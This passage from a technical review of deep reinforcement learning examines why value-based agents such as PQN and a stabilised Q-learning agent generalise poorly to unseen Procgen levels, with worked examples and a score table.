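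The experiment shows that the same gameplay can produce a policy that does better on unseen levels, without new levels or more exploration. It does not establish that removing TD learning caused the gain, because copying also keeps the targets fixed and trains the new network on a large store of varied screens from the start. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the benefit to variety. It recommends copying the average of several policies on a diverse set of states, and finds that this generalises significantly better than the original agent in a grid of four rooms. The teachers on Procgen were PPO agents, so the result also leaves open how much a DQN would gain.

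### Q-learning without a replay buffer

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) kept Q-learning but changed the training method. Their PQN, introduced in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, is a parallelised Q-network with no target network or large replay buffer. The agent plays many copies of a game at once, trains on the latest stretch of play and then discards it, much as PPO does.

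Without a target network, sharing weights between states can make the value estimates grow without limit. Suppose a value function has one weight, w, and gives a state the value w and its successor the value 2w. There are no rewards, so both true values are 0. With γ = 0.99, the target for the state is 1.98w, which is further from zero than the current estimate unless w is 0. Starting from w = 1 with a step size of 0.1, fifty updates of that state would raise w above 100.

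PQN limits this with layer normalisation, which subtracts the average from a layer's activities on each screen and divides by their spread. In the form Gallici and colleagues analyse, the vector of activities has length at most 1 on every screen, so a successor cannot have twice the activity of the state before it. They prove that, with a wide enough layer and a small penalty on the weights, TD learning converges without a target network, even on off-policy data. The estimates may still converge to wrong values.

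PQN's targets also look further ahead than one step:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ [ λ Rₜ₊₁ + (1 − λ) max Q(sₜ₊₁, a′) ]

With λ = 0 this is the ordinary Q-learning target. On ten Atari games, agents trained with λ = 0.65 scored significantly higher than those trained with λ = 0, which fits Bengio and colleagues' finding that less bootstrapping improves sharing between states. But the agents played the same games they had trained on, so the higher scores could come from faster learning.

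Craftax, a survival game based on Crafter and the dungeon game NetHack, was the closest PQN's tests came to a family of task variants. After a billion steps, PQN with a memory scored 16 per cent, compared with 15.3 per cent for PPO with a memory. The difference is small, but it suggests that value-based learning can match PPO in a varied world. The main experiments did not test the agents on a separate set of unseen worlds, so they show better learning in training but do not measure the generalisation gap.

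Discarding old data seems to have made PQN faster to train but no better at playing, since adding a buffer of a million moves made training about six times slower and left final performance unchanged. Gallici and colleagues found that PQN benefited from playing more copies of the game at once, but *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) found no significant gain from this. It suggests that the loss function may explain why PQN and PPO respond differently to the extra copies.

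### Controlled bootstrapping on Procgen

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* tests unseen levels. It describes a feedback loop between the estimated value of a rewarded move and that of the same move on the next screen, which is a case of harmful sharing between states. To break the loop, the agent cannot use the same action in the target for a move that earned a reward.

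This rule can also make a correct target wrong. In the corridor example at the start, the best move after stepping right was to go right again, which gave a target of 5.5. The constrained target has to use the value of 3 for going left, which gives 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, even if 5.5 is correct. The rule may therefore hurt performance in games like Chaser, where an agent often collects a line of rewards by moving in one direction.

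The agent uses 16 networks, each predicting 51 quantiles of the return. When one network computes its target, another chooses the next action, so a network that overrates an action is less likely to inflate its own target. On Procgen, the agent plays 128 copies of a game at once, stores the last 100,000 moves and trains on random batches of 256. It sees only the current screen. The paper justifies this by calling Procgen fully observable, although many of the games show only part of a level. The agent makes no random moves during the test.

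The table shows the unseen-level scores for nine of the 16 games, alongside the scores of an agent that cannot see the screen:

| Game | Agent that cannot see | PPO | Stabilised Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 2.5 | 25.0 | 54.9 |
| BigFish | 1.0 | 3.0 | 18.1 |
| Dodgeball | 1.5 | 2.2 | 16.0 |
| Climber | 2.0 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| Miner | 1.5 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| CoinRun | 5.0 | 8.8 | 6.0 |
| Chaser | 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
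| Heist | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Maze | 5.0 | 5.7 | 2.0 |

The stabilised agent scored higher than PPO in nine of the 16 games and lower in the other seven. In Heist and Maze it did worse than an agent that cannot see, perhaps because it got stuck.

The stabilised agent's published average is 0.40, against 0.33 for PPO. Converting the individual scores to the scale of Cobbe and colleagues gives averages of 0.34 and 0.33. The published 0.40 fits the scores if the negative results in Heist and Maze count as zero, but that would also raise PPO to 0.34. The stabilised agent still has a clear lead on the interquartile mean.

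In Miner, EDE scored only 0.7, but the stabilised agent, which also learns Q-values, scored 6.1, so value-based learning can work on Miner's levels, even if PPO still does better.

The paper plots training scores without listing them, so it is unclear whether the higher scores on unseen levels come from better learning or better transfer. Averaging 16 networks could help with both. Bengio and colleagues suggest that averaging makes the errors of neighbouring states agree more often, which would let the networks share more safely between states. This is a guess, because the paper does not measure sharing.

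### Does weak sharing cause the failure?

*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), Lyle's thesis, points out that a network needs some sharing between states to generalise, but strong sharing does not guarantee correct predictions. In Ninja, a network that associates black backgrounds with high values shares strongly but makes wrong predictions on a new level. Measuring how much a network shares therefore does not show whether the sharing is based on relevant features.

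Alternatively, value overfitting could cause both the weak sharing and the poor scores on new levels, even with perfectly accurate targets. This cannot fully explain the weak sharing, because Bengio and colleagues changed only the targets in their Atari comparison and sharing changed too. But they did not test those networks on unseen levels.

The benefit of longer updates is also weak evidence for the theory, because Sarsa(λ) beat one-step Q-learning even on the five-by-five grid, where nothing is shared between states. A gain from λ in a deep network might therefore come simply from passing rewards back faster.

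Weak generalisation between states best explains cases where a value-based agent learns its training levels well but falls behind on new ones, as EDE did against IDAAC in Climber. IDAAC's separate policy and value networks could also explain that gap. To test which explanation is right, researchers could train a fresh network to copy EDE's final policy and evaluate it on the same unseen levels, as Lyle and colleagues did with PPO.

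Weak sharing between states does not explain low training scores as well, since a network that memorises each screen should eventually do well on levels it sees repeatedly. Weak sharing could still slow learning if the agent has to learn thousands of similar screens one by one. More sharing would not necessarily help, because strong sharing combined with inconsistent targets was associated with much worse play in Ms. Pac-Man. Researchers would probably have to make the targets more consistent as well.
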